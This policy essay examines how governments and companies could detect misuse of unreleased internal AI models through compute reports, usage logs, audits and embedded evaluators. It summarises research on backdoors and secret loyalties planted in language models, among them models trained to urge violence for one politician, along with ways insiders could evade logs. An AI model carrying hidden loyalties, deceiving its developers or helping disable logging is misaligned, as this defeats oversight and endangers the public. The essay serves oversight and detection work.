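The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

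By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Companies often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is very helpful for judging insiders' power, because insiders may well have the same ones. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

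CAISI therefore probably knows more about what unreleased models can do than any other American civilian agency. But the arrangement is voluntary, and testing a model in a government facility doesn't show how the company's own staff use it.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that extended the voluntary approach. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision, according to Crowell & Moring.

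Officials also had until 1 August to design a framework for early access, which they have not published. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the framework was meant to let a company ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

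The 30 days count back from a model's release date. A model that a company never intends to release has no such date, so the most secret models are the least likely to be reported.

### What the reports reveal

The table below shows what each arrangement would tell officials about a model that stays inside the company.

| Arrangement | That the model exists | What it can do | Who uses it | For what | Compute |
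|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Perhaps; the company need not list its models | Only as it bears on catastrophic risk, in summary | No | Only uses that carry catastrophic risk | At most, that training passed 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California | No | As in California | As in California |
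| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California; auditors may see more | No | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the model counts as placed on the market | In detail, on the same condition; otherwise little | No | In general terms at most | That training passed 10²⁵ operations, on the same condition |
| CAISI agreements | Yes, if the company submits the model | Yes, mainly for national security | No | No | No |
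| June 2026 executive order | Only if the company comes forward | Hacking ability | Only outside partners with early access | No | No |

No reporting requirement in force or about to take effect would show officials which people inside a company use its best model or how much compute they use to run it.

Most of what officials learn stays with them. California's summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymized information about safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the summaries. The law also lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York allows more sharing between agencies. Its office may forward summaries to other government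 bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

CAISI's May announcement gave the number of evaluations but no results. The executive order's hacking tests are classified from the start. To learn about unreleased models in late 2026, anyone outside government therefore has to rely on leaks and what the companies choose to publish, which is how the public learned about Mythos and Model 2.

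### Where internal models slip through

Kwon and Casper published their comparison in January 2026, before Illinois acted and before the June order. They read the texts of the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. They looked for ways a model used internally could escape oversight and found weaknesses in all four.

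California and New York both require a company to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company could say that a model its engineers use all day is still in testing. The federal bill covers all developers of advanced AI but defines deployment as giving access outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules wouldn't affect one that stays in-house.

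Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty to report on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive systems. Regulators would depend on the company's own description of this. A threshold based on the total compute used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

Timing is a bigger problem, because an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be substantially different, but each change was small, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report. The quarterly summary comes later and lacks the test data an official would need to check it. The EU rules require a new assessment after a material change,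 but the company also decides what counts as material.

Regulators also can't ask about companies or models they don't know exist. The federal bill would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is far more than the states get, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. This is less of a problem for companies than Kwon and Casper suggest, since the leading developers are few and well known. It is a much bigger problem for models, and New York's register will list the developers but not the models they are running.

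These criticisms of the texts are convincing, but reading the texts can't show how companies behave under them. SB 53 had barely taken effect when the paper came out, and a company might report much more than it has to. Kwon and Casper also concentrate on whether the rules would cover an internal model at all. Even if they did, the company might not have to report an insider's abuse of it.

### An executive who trades or campaigns

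Suppose an executive at a large AI company in San Francisco uses an unreleased model in the evenings to choose trades, and earns $20 million from them in a year. The company has assessed the model thoroughly and follows every rule.

Under SB 53 the company has nothing to report about this. Nobody dies, and the law covers only harm from certain listed actions by the model, which do not include trading. Even if the trades were criminal, the listed crimes count only when the model commits them without meaningful human oversight. The law also does not treat a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. If the executive bet against a company and wiped $5 billion off its market value, the law would count the damage as zero. A crash in bonds or currencies might count as lost property, but the model would still have to do something on the list. The company's next summary could truthfully say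 that the risk from internal use is low.

New York and Illinois copied the rule on shares, so the answer is the same there. New York's office is part of a financial regulator, and the state attorney general, who may receive the summaries, prosecutes securities fraud. But a summary of catastrophic risk would give neither of them a reason to look at the executive's brokerage account.

Now suppose the executive has the model plan a campaign against a senator who wants to regulate the company. The model studies the senator's weaknesses and writes personalized messages to two million voters. Again the state laws require no report, since the harm, if there is any, is to an election. The officials who enforce campaign finance law would have to hear about the campaign some other way.

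Europe comes closest to covering this. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories must assess, so a company's assessment for European regulators ought to consider whether its model could sway many voters. But the assessment would describe the model's general ability, not what one executive did with it. An American executive targeting American voters would probably fall outside the Act anyway. A company would also have a fair argument that the trading was a purely internal use.

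The federal arrangements would miss both cases. If CAISI tested for persuasion or forecasting, it might well find that the model is good at them, but its evaluators don't read the company's logs. A model could also be very good at predicting markets but too weak at hacking to count as a covered frontier model under the June order. Even if it did count, the company could decline to take part.

Because the state definition requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, it covers a model that kills on its own initiative more clearly than one that kills under an executive's close direction. Read literally, it could exclude a chief executive personally commanding a force of armed drones, unless the weapons were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The killings would still be crimes under other laws, but on that reading the company would have had no duty to report the risk beforehand.

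The incident rules might also not cover insiders who tamper with a model. In all three states, unauthorized copying or modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee took a copy home to trade with, or planted a secret loyalty in the next version, the company would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt. If the altered model then deceived its developer to get around monitoring, the company might have to report that, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A chief executive can usually authorize a change to the model, and the provision on unauthorized changes would then not apply.

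Legislators had reasons for drafting the rules this way. They were trying to stop disasters without making companies report every use of their software, and prosecutors have other laws for fraud and election offenses. But those laws rely on someone noticing the offense, and the AI reports don't help anyone do that.

New York could partly fix this without a new statute. The New York State Senate allowed its new office to consider additional reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", and a list of who has access to unreleased models would be a natural addition. But the rule would have to fit the law's purpose, and a company's lawyers would argue that an executive's trading has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

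## Reporting how computing power is divided and who uses the models

A list of people with access would show who could misuse an unreleased model, but officials would need two more records to find out whether anyone had. A *compute report* states how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use and customers, and could expose large-scale activity such as a secret training run. A *usage log* records who ran a model, when, on what task and with how much compute, and could help officials trace misuse to one person.

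American and European rules don't require either record for internal models, but the companies probably hold much of the underlying data already because compute is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, almost half its revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The company also spent years building software that assigns its work to chips from several suppliers, and such software almost certainly has to track which job is running where.

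### Counting the chips

The count starts with chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. A company with a million chips has 168 million chip-hours a week. A compute report should list idle hours separately, since a hidden job could otherwise pass as idle time.

Companies use several kinds of chips that run at different speeds, so analysts convert them to a common unit based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by comparing how many simple operations each chip can theoretically perform per second. By that measure, one Amazon Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, and the shortfall depends on the task, so officials would want the unconverted hours for each type of chip as well as the converted total.

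Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 615,000. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to outside customers, and Epoch AI can only guess how the chips are divided among these uses.

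Companies also need a common rule for which chips to count. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, it uses chips that OpenAI doesn't control and probably doesn't count. Epoch AI thinks these could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models, so its compute spending probably includes them. An investor might reasonably accept either method, but a government worried about insiders should ask for every chip that runs the company's models, whoever owns it, and who controls each group of chips.

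### Dividing the total

Very little is public about how AI companies divide their compute. The best figures come from press reports and from documents that companies published when they went public. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Research and development (R&D) includes training and experiments.

| Company | Period | Compute for R&D | Compute for customers | Final training runs as a share of R&D |
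|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not known |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI compiled the spending figures for Anthropic and the Chinese companies, and warns that the Anthropic figures are somewhat speculative. The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses slightly different periods for MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's split had changed by 2025, when about half its compute went to customers.

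A final training run produces the version of a model that the company releases. The rest of the R&D compute goes to testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on this other work in 2024, and outsiders had no product that showed where the money went. Diverted compute would be easiest to hide in this work. Even an honest company would struggle to account for every hour, because experiments fail, wait for other jobs and leave chips idle.

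None of these sources lists internal use separately. If an executive spent an evening using an unreleased model, the developer would probably record the cost as R&D or a general expense. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, notes that the company's published compute expense covers more than serving customers.

Companies would need a rule for what goes in a line for internal use. Suppose an engineer tells a group of AI agents to improve a training method. The agents use compute to think, and the experiments they launch use more. If the company counts all of it as experiments, internal use will look small even when models are doing most of the research. A better rule would first separate chips running a finished model from chips training a new one, then divide the first group between customers and the company's own staff. Staff use would include the engineer's agents.

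### Measuring how much research the models do

Knowing how computing power is divided would also help officials judge how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI. OpenAI wrote in its June policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress" toward AI that improves itself. It wants CAISI to urgently develop indicators with companies, academics and security agencies. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors would check them periodically. The assessors would also look at highly capable models in internal use and at how developers monitor them.

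OpenAI does not say what the indicators should be. A compute report could include a simple one, the number of research agents running for each human researcher. If a company has 1,000 researchers and runs ten research agents on each of 100,000 chips, there are 1,000 agents for each researcher. The company could also report what share of its experiments an agent designed and launched without a person's approval. These figures would be easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a thousand agents might be duplicating each other's work, while a few might be making the discoveries that matter. Officials would need to compare the figures with results, such as how much compute the company now needs to reach a given level of performance.

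OpenAI has an interest in the outcome of its proposal, which would leave deployment decisions to developers. CAISI could recommend changes but not block anything. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state rules on the same risks. The mandatory tests would take place before public release, so they would miss a model that is never released, although the periodic assessments could cover it.

Such indicators also wouldn't reveal much about personal abuse. A company could truthfully report that agents do 70% of its research, and the figure wouldn't show that the chief executive had used some of them to plan a campaign.

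### Checking the total against outside records

A company that wanted to hide a large project could leave some chips out of its report. Officials can check for this by comparing the reported total with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use.

Epoch AI has similarly estimated OpenAI's computing power from outside the company. OpenAI has said that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the company's chips were a similar mix to those Nvidia had been selling, worked out how much power each type needs in a server, and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year by the rental price of a chip, which gave 1.64 million, only 6% less.

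The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. They conflict for Anthropic, whose estimated power capacity at the end of 2025 was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, though it had reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or the two figures may cover different things. The power estimate also isn't ideal because it came from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

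Officials who could demand invoices and meter readings would do much better than this, but they would still have to allow for delays between buying chips and switching them on. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Accounting rules spread the cost of such leases over time, so a month's expenses will be a less reliable guide to how many chips were running that month.

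Strauss and O'Reilly also complain that Anthropic's filing to go public doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, which a reconciliation would need. They want AI companies to report in a standard form, as American oil and gas producers must. Those producers use common definitions to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of a barrel. For AI companies the unit would be the token, the small piece of text or other data by which Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales. Strauss and O'Reilly are thinking of investors, so their proposal covers tokens that models process for customers. A government could also ask for the number of tokens that models process for the company's own staff.

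Suppliers can provide a second count of an AI company's computing power. In the newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors pieced together much of Anthropic's finances before the company had published any accounts, partly from the records of the companies it pays for compute. Data center owners know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. If they had to report this, an AI company would need their help to hide rented chips.

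These checks cover only a company's total computing power. A chip uses about the same electricity and costs the same to rent whether it is testing a medical model or designing a weapon. If a company truthfully reports having a million chips but misreports what 2,000 of them are used for, the invoices, bills and meter readings will still match its report. Officials can check the reported uses only against the company's internal records.

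### From totals to people

A useful entry in a usage log would include:

- the person responsible
- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the project and the stated purpose
- the start and end times, and the compute used
- the model's standing instructions, and the tools and data it could reach

Usage logs have to name a human as the person responsible. An employee can start one agent that starts hundreds of others, and a log that treats each agent as a separate user would be useless to an investigator. Every agent should therefore carry the identity of the person who started the first one. Logs should also record the exact model version, as the confusion over Mythos checkpoints showed.

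Asking people to state a purpose is useful even though a dishonest person will enter something harmless, because that puts a false statement on record. An executive who labeled a project "customer research" and used it to study a senator's private life would later find it hard to claim that the project was authorized.

Companies could use the same logs to enforce their own rules. Stix and colleagues recommend several levels of access to powerful internal models, based on what each person needs and possibly on a security clearance. A dedicated team would monitor use, and a board would supervise decisions about internal deployment. Without logs, the team could only check who had permission to use a model.

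A company could keep its own logs and send the government a quarterly summary listing each project's chip-hours, headcount, model version and purpose, along with the names of everyone who had used a model without its normal safeguards. Officials could then ask for the log entries behind any figure that looked odd.

Most odd figures will have ordinary explanations, such as a crashed job that someone ran again or reserved chips that a team forgot to release. Investigators should look for these first, then compare the compute with what it produced. If a project labeled as safety testing used 2,000 chips for six weeks, there should be test results. If there are none, investigators should check who started the jobs and what instructions the model received.

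### A diversion of 0.2%

Suppose a company has a million chips, probably fewer than OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Someone who controls the computing schedule takes 0.2% of them, or 2,000 chips, for a private project. If each chip can run ten agents, the project has 20,000 agents. They work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a forty-hour job. If they work as fast and as well as people do, they do the work of 84,000 full-time workers.

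Token prices provide a rough check on the assumption of ten agents per chip. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 10,500 tokens per agent per hour. Anthropic charges $20 for a million tokens written by Opus 5.5, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company paid about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of an H100. If the price of the tokens at least covers the chip's rent, each chip must produce at least 97,500 tokens an hour, enough for about nine agents.

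Nine agents per chip could be too low, because Anthropic presumably hopes to make a profit and because reading text costs less than writing it. It could also be too high, because Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens from Fable 5.1, a stronger model, and the same calculation with that price gives fewer than four. Agents that write constantly would also use more tokens than agents that often wait for a database. Ten is a reasonable guess for this kind of work, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

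A compute report rounded to the nearest 1% could easily miss 84,000 workers. It would list internal use as 6% whether the true figure was 6.0% or 6.2%. The extra 0.2 percentage points would sometimes push the figure up to the next whole number, but so would ordinary changes between quarters. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. The diverted computing power would account for about $20 million of the $9.9 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

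The diversion would also shrink as a share of the company's computing power. If better software lets each chip do three times as much work, the same 20,000 agents need only 667 chips, or 0.07% of the total. Companies are also buying chips quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the company's total grew to four million chips, the diversion would be 0.017%, a twelfth of its original share. A rule requiring companies to explain any project that used more than 0.2% of their compute would therefore become much weaker within a year or two. A limit on the number of agents or tokens would last longer, although it would also need revising as agents improved.

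The table compares covert uses of different sizes, under the same assumption of a million chips and ten agents per chip. The training run is the same size as the earlier example of 90,000 chips running for three months.

| Covert use | Chips | Share of total | Record most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive asks one agent for trading ideas | 0.1 | 0.00001% | Individual entries in the usage log |
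| 950 agents work on a project for 21 hours | 95 | 0.01%, for less than a day | Usage log, by person and project |
| 20,000 agents work all week | 2,000 | 0.2% | Internal use, by project |
| A secret training run | 90,000 | 9% | Compute report |

A compute report would be a good way for officials to find a secret training run, and it might help them detect a very large covert workforce of AI agents. They would need usage logs to catch an insider who trades or plans a campaign with only a few agents.

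Logs also don't record what people do with a model's output. Suppose a company pays a security engineer to search for software flaws with its best model, and the engineer finds twenty, reports nineteen and sells one. The log shows the right person using the right model on the right project. Or suppose an analyst asks the model to forecast chip prices so that the company can plan its purchases, and an executive who reads the forecast buys shares in a chip maker. In both cases the use of the model was permitted and the abuse happened afterwards. The log can help prove where the information came from, but only once the sale or trade has been discovered.

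### Getting around the records

The easiest way to hide a project is to label it as routine work. Companies can make this harder by having their finance department, or the team that monitors internal use, assign the labels. Reviewers can then read a random sample of the work and check whether it matches its labels. If a share *f* of internal use has a false label, and a reviewer reads *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

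If internal use takes a tenth of the million chips, the 2,000 diverted chips make up 2% of it, and a reviewer who reads 150 samples has a 95% chance of finding at least one from the private project. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes a false label on sight, which a careful plotter would try to prevent. The 950 agents that worked for 21 hours are much harder to catch because they account for only about 0.012% of a week's internal use, and 150 samples would find them less than 2% of the time. Companies should review some users more closely than others, starting with senior people and anyone who can remove a model's safeguards. There are few enough of them for a reviewer to check a large share of what they do.

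Executives will have legitimate reasons to want to stay out of the logs. They discuss mergers, lawsuits and dismissals, and some of their conversations with lawyers are legally protected. A company could record the same basic facts about everyone's use, including the time, model, project and compute, but seal the contents of sensitive sessions. A court or an independent reviewer could unseal those contents if there were grounds for suspicion.

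A change in settings can also quietly create an exemption. The setting that turned off logging for Anthropic's contractors was apparently an accident, but someone could do the same deliberately. Forethought recommends security that holds up even against senior executives. For usage logs, this could mean that a model can't answer until the system has written an entry, that executives can't edit the entries, and that turning logging off requires two people from different departments. The company could also report to officials every quarter how many accounts had no logging, a number that should be zero.

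AI agents now write much of the companies' software, so an executive who couldn't persuade an engineer to weaken the logging system might ask a model to do it instead. Forethought wants models that work on AI development to refuse requests to get around security, and companies could test for this before giving a model access to the logging code. The test would be of little use if someone had already trained the model to obey that executive in secret.

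An insider could avoid the company's logs by copying the model and running it on rented chips, which are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers were probably using less than half of the chips in operation. At $2 an hour each, roughly the market price in 2024, 2,000 H100s would cost about $35 million a year. Prices have risen since, but a wealthy founder could still afford it.

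The insider would first have to take the model's weights out of the company. These files are very large, so the company can record every copy and block unusual transfers. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a certain number of chips, which would cover the 2,000-chip project but not someone running a handful of agents. A company might also hide chips by renting them through a subsidiary, so a compute report should include every business that the company or its owners control. Someone like Musk, for example, could move work between his companies without buying or selling anything on the open market.

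The companies' strongest objection is that these reports contain trade secrets. According to Forlini, Anthropic already worries that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into how much compute it needs. A rival would learn much more from a detailed breakdown. If the share of compute going to training suddenly doubled, competitors could guess that a new model was coming and roughly when.

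This is a fair objection to publishing the figures. The usual remedy is to round or delay them, but rounding would hide a 0.2% diversion. Companies could instead send exact figures to officials in confidence and publish rounded ones a few months later. MiniMax and Z.ai both published their R&D compute spending when they went public. They are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI and have less to protect, but their disclosures suggest that a company can reveal at least the broad split. The exact figures would still be very valuable to investors and foreign spies, so few officials should see them.

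Logs would also expose private information about staff. Some employees will ask the models about their health, their marriages or their chances of finding another job, whatever the rules are. An employee who suspects the company of breaking the law might ask how to contact a regulator. If managers could search the logs for that question, the powerful insiders the logs are meant to catch could use them to identify the employee.

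Some protections are fairly simple. The company could give staff an ordinary public model for personal questions, not linked to the unreleased model's logs. Reviewers could see code numbers instead of names, and someone outside the management chain could hold the key matching the two. The company could also forbid managers to use the logs to assess performance or look for leaks, and delete the contents of ordinary sessions after a fixed period. That period can't be too short. Anthropic took almost a year to notice its contractor problem, so a company that deleted everything after 90 days would have lost most of the evidence by then.

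Senior people should get less of this protection. An engineer using a model with its safeguards on, for a project a manager assigned, can't do much harm with it. A chief executive with an unrestricted model can do far more harm and has less reason to worry about what a superior will find in the logs.

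## Verifying the reports: audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

An executive who abuses an unreleased model won't disclose it in a quarterly summary. Outside records can confirm a company's total compute, but they can't confirm its usage logs or show whether someone has trained a model to serve one person. To learn more, officials would have to examine the model, put someone inside the company, or hear from an employee.

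### Searching a model for a hidden purpose

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective planted in a model. Companies often train a model by having a second model score its answers, and the first can learn to exploit quirks in the scoring. The researchers gave their model documents describing many such quirks, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for catering to some of them. The model began catering to the others too, without being rewarded for it. When people asked about its aims, it didn't mention catering to these quirks.

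Four teams then searched the model for worrying behavior without knowing what the experimenters had planted. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. Its members could see odd answers, such as strange recipes, but these were weak evidence of a hidden aim. The other teams could search the training data for the documents about scoring models, or use software that picks out the concepts active inside a model as it writes. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that most outside auditors work under the same limits as the fourth team.

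A real audit would be harder because the teams in this experiment knew there was something to find. The planted aim also affected ordinary answers, whereas a secret loyalty might show only rarely.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model, to be secretly loyal to one politician. The versions ranged from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the training used about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage on the politician's behalf, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. Other conversations taught them to refuse when the trigger was missing or the user favored someone else.

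After training, each model urged the user on in about 70% of the test conversations that contained the trigger, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and at most 1% of those that involved a different politician. The models behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary requests.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts each. These included asking the models directly about their loyalties and writing the first words of an answer for them to continue. None of the methods worked when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or even when the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts. An automated auditor called Petri also failed to tell the loyal models from untouched ones unless it had nearly all the answers in advance.

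For the abuses that worry Forethought, though, an auditor could guess the name, because few people at an AI company could both plant a loyalty and benefit from it. If a question naming the right person exposes the loyalty one time in ten, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of at least one success, so checking 20 suspects would take only 600 questions. This estimate is too optimistic, because repeated attempts with similar wording tend to fail together and a plotter could train the model to withstand exactly these questions. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal training examples into a much larger set of harmless ones, direct questions with the right name exposed the loyalty 3% of the time or never, although it remained strong.

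Reading the training data worked better. A cheap AI model rated how worrying random training conversations looked, and it picked out planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. At that share, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 96% chance of containing at least one planted example, but a careful plotter would use far fewer. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor (a hidden response to a fixed trigger) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a company's training data had 100 million documents, an auditor would have to read about 1.2 million to have a 95% chance of coming across one of the 250. An AI could read that many, but it would also have to recognize the document as suspicious.

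The auditor also depends on the company for the data. An executive who had planted a loyalty in a model would hand over everything except the conversations used to train it in. Training on 60,000 conversations takes so little compute that officials would never notice it in a compute report. Companies could make such omissions harder to hide by recording a digital fingerprint of each batch of data as they train on it and storing the fingerprints where no single executive can change them. An auditor could then check that the files matched the fingerprints. Forethought also wants auditors to examine the training code, which would help them find unlisted rounds of training.

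Even a perfect audit of a model would not rule out misuse by the people with access to it. A model with no secret loyalty will still plan trades or a lobbying campaign for a company executive who is allowed to use it. Someone also has to choose the auditor, and Dillingham and colleagues note that federal testers work for an executive branch that might want models to be secretly loyal to it.

### Evaluators inside the company

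Audits also tend to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example whether its monitoring covers every use.

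Embedded evaluators would be present earlier. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. Both companies have since begun admitting them, on quite different terms.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology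 site Clubic, that Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto over what the evaluators publish.

METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the first assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

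METR's staff have already handled much of the data that an official would need to check a compute report, which is encouraging for anyone who wants such reports. The public can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what they covered. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still have to trust METR.

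OpenAI signed up four organizations a month later: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the program as a pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
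|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Models, data and documents for an agreed project; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews for the first report | Apollo Research can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the first report | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
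| Delay | METR published a week after finishing its work on site | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Right to publish | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Much the same, but Apollo Research needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |

Transluce will examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models over six weeks. It can send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI bars it from telling the public what it finds. Of OpenAI's restrictions, this would be the most damaging for a government that relied on published reports, because such a government would learn nothing from Transluce about the models it most wanted to know about.

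The rules on conversations with employees matter almost as much. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Such requests would work for technical questions, but it's hard to imagine an employee using this process to report a vice president.

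Neither arrangement is designed to catch misuse by executives. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what its six people will examine in four months at OpenAI: whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These questions don't cover a model that helps an executive pick shares, because it isn't subverting anyone's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes similar limits on the other evaluators. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

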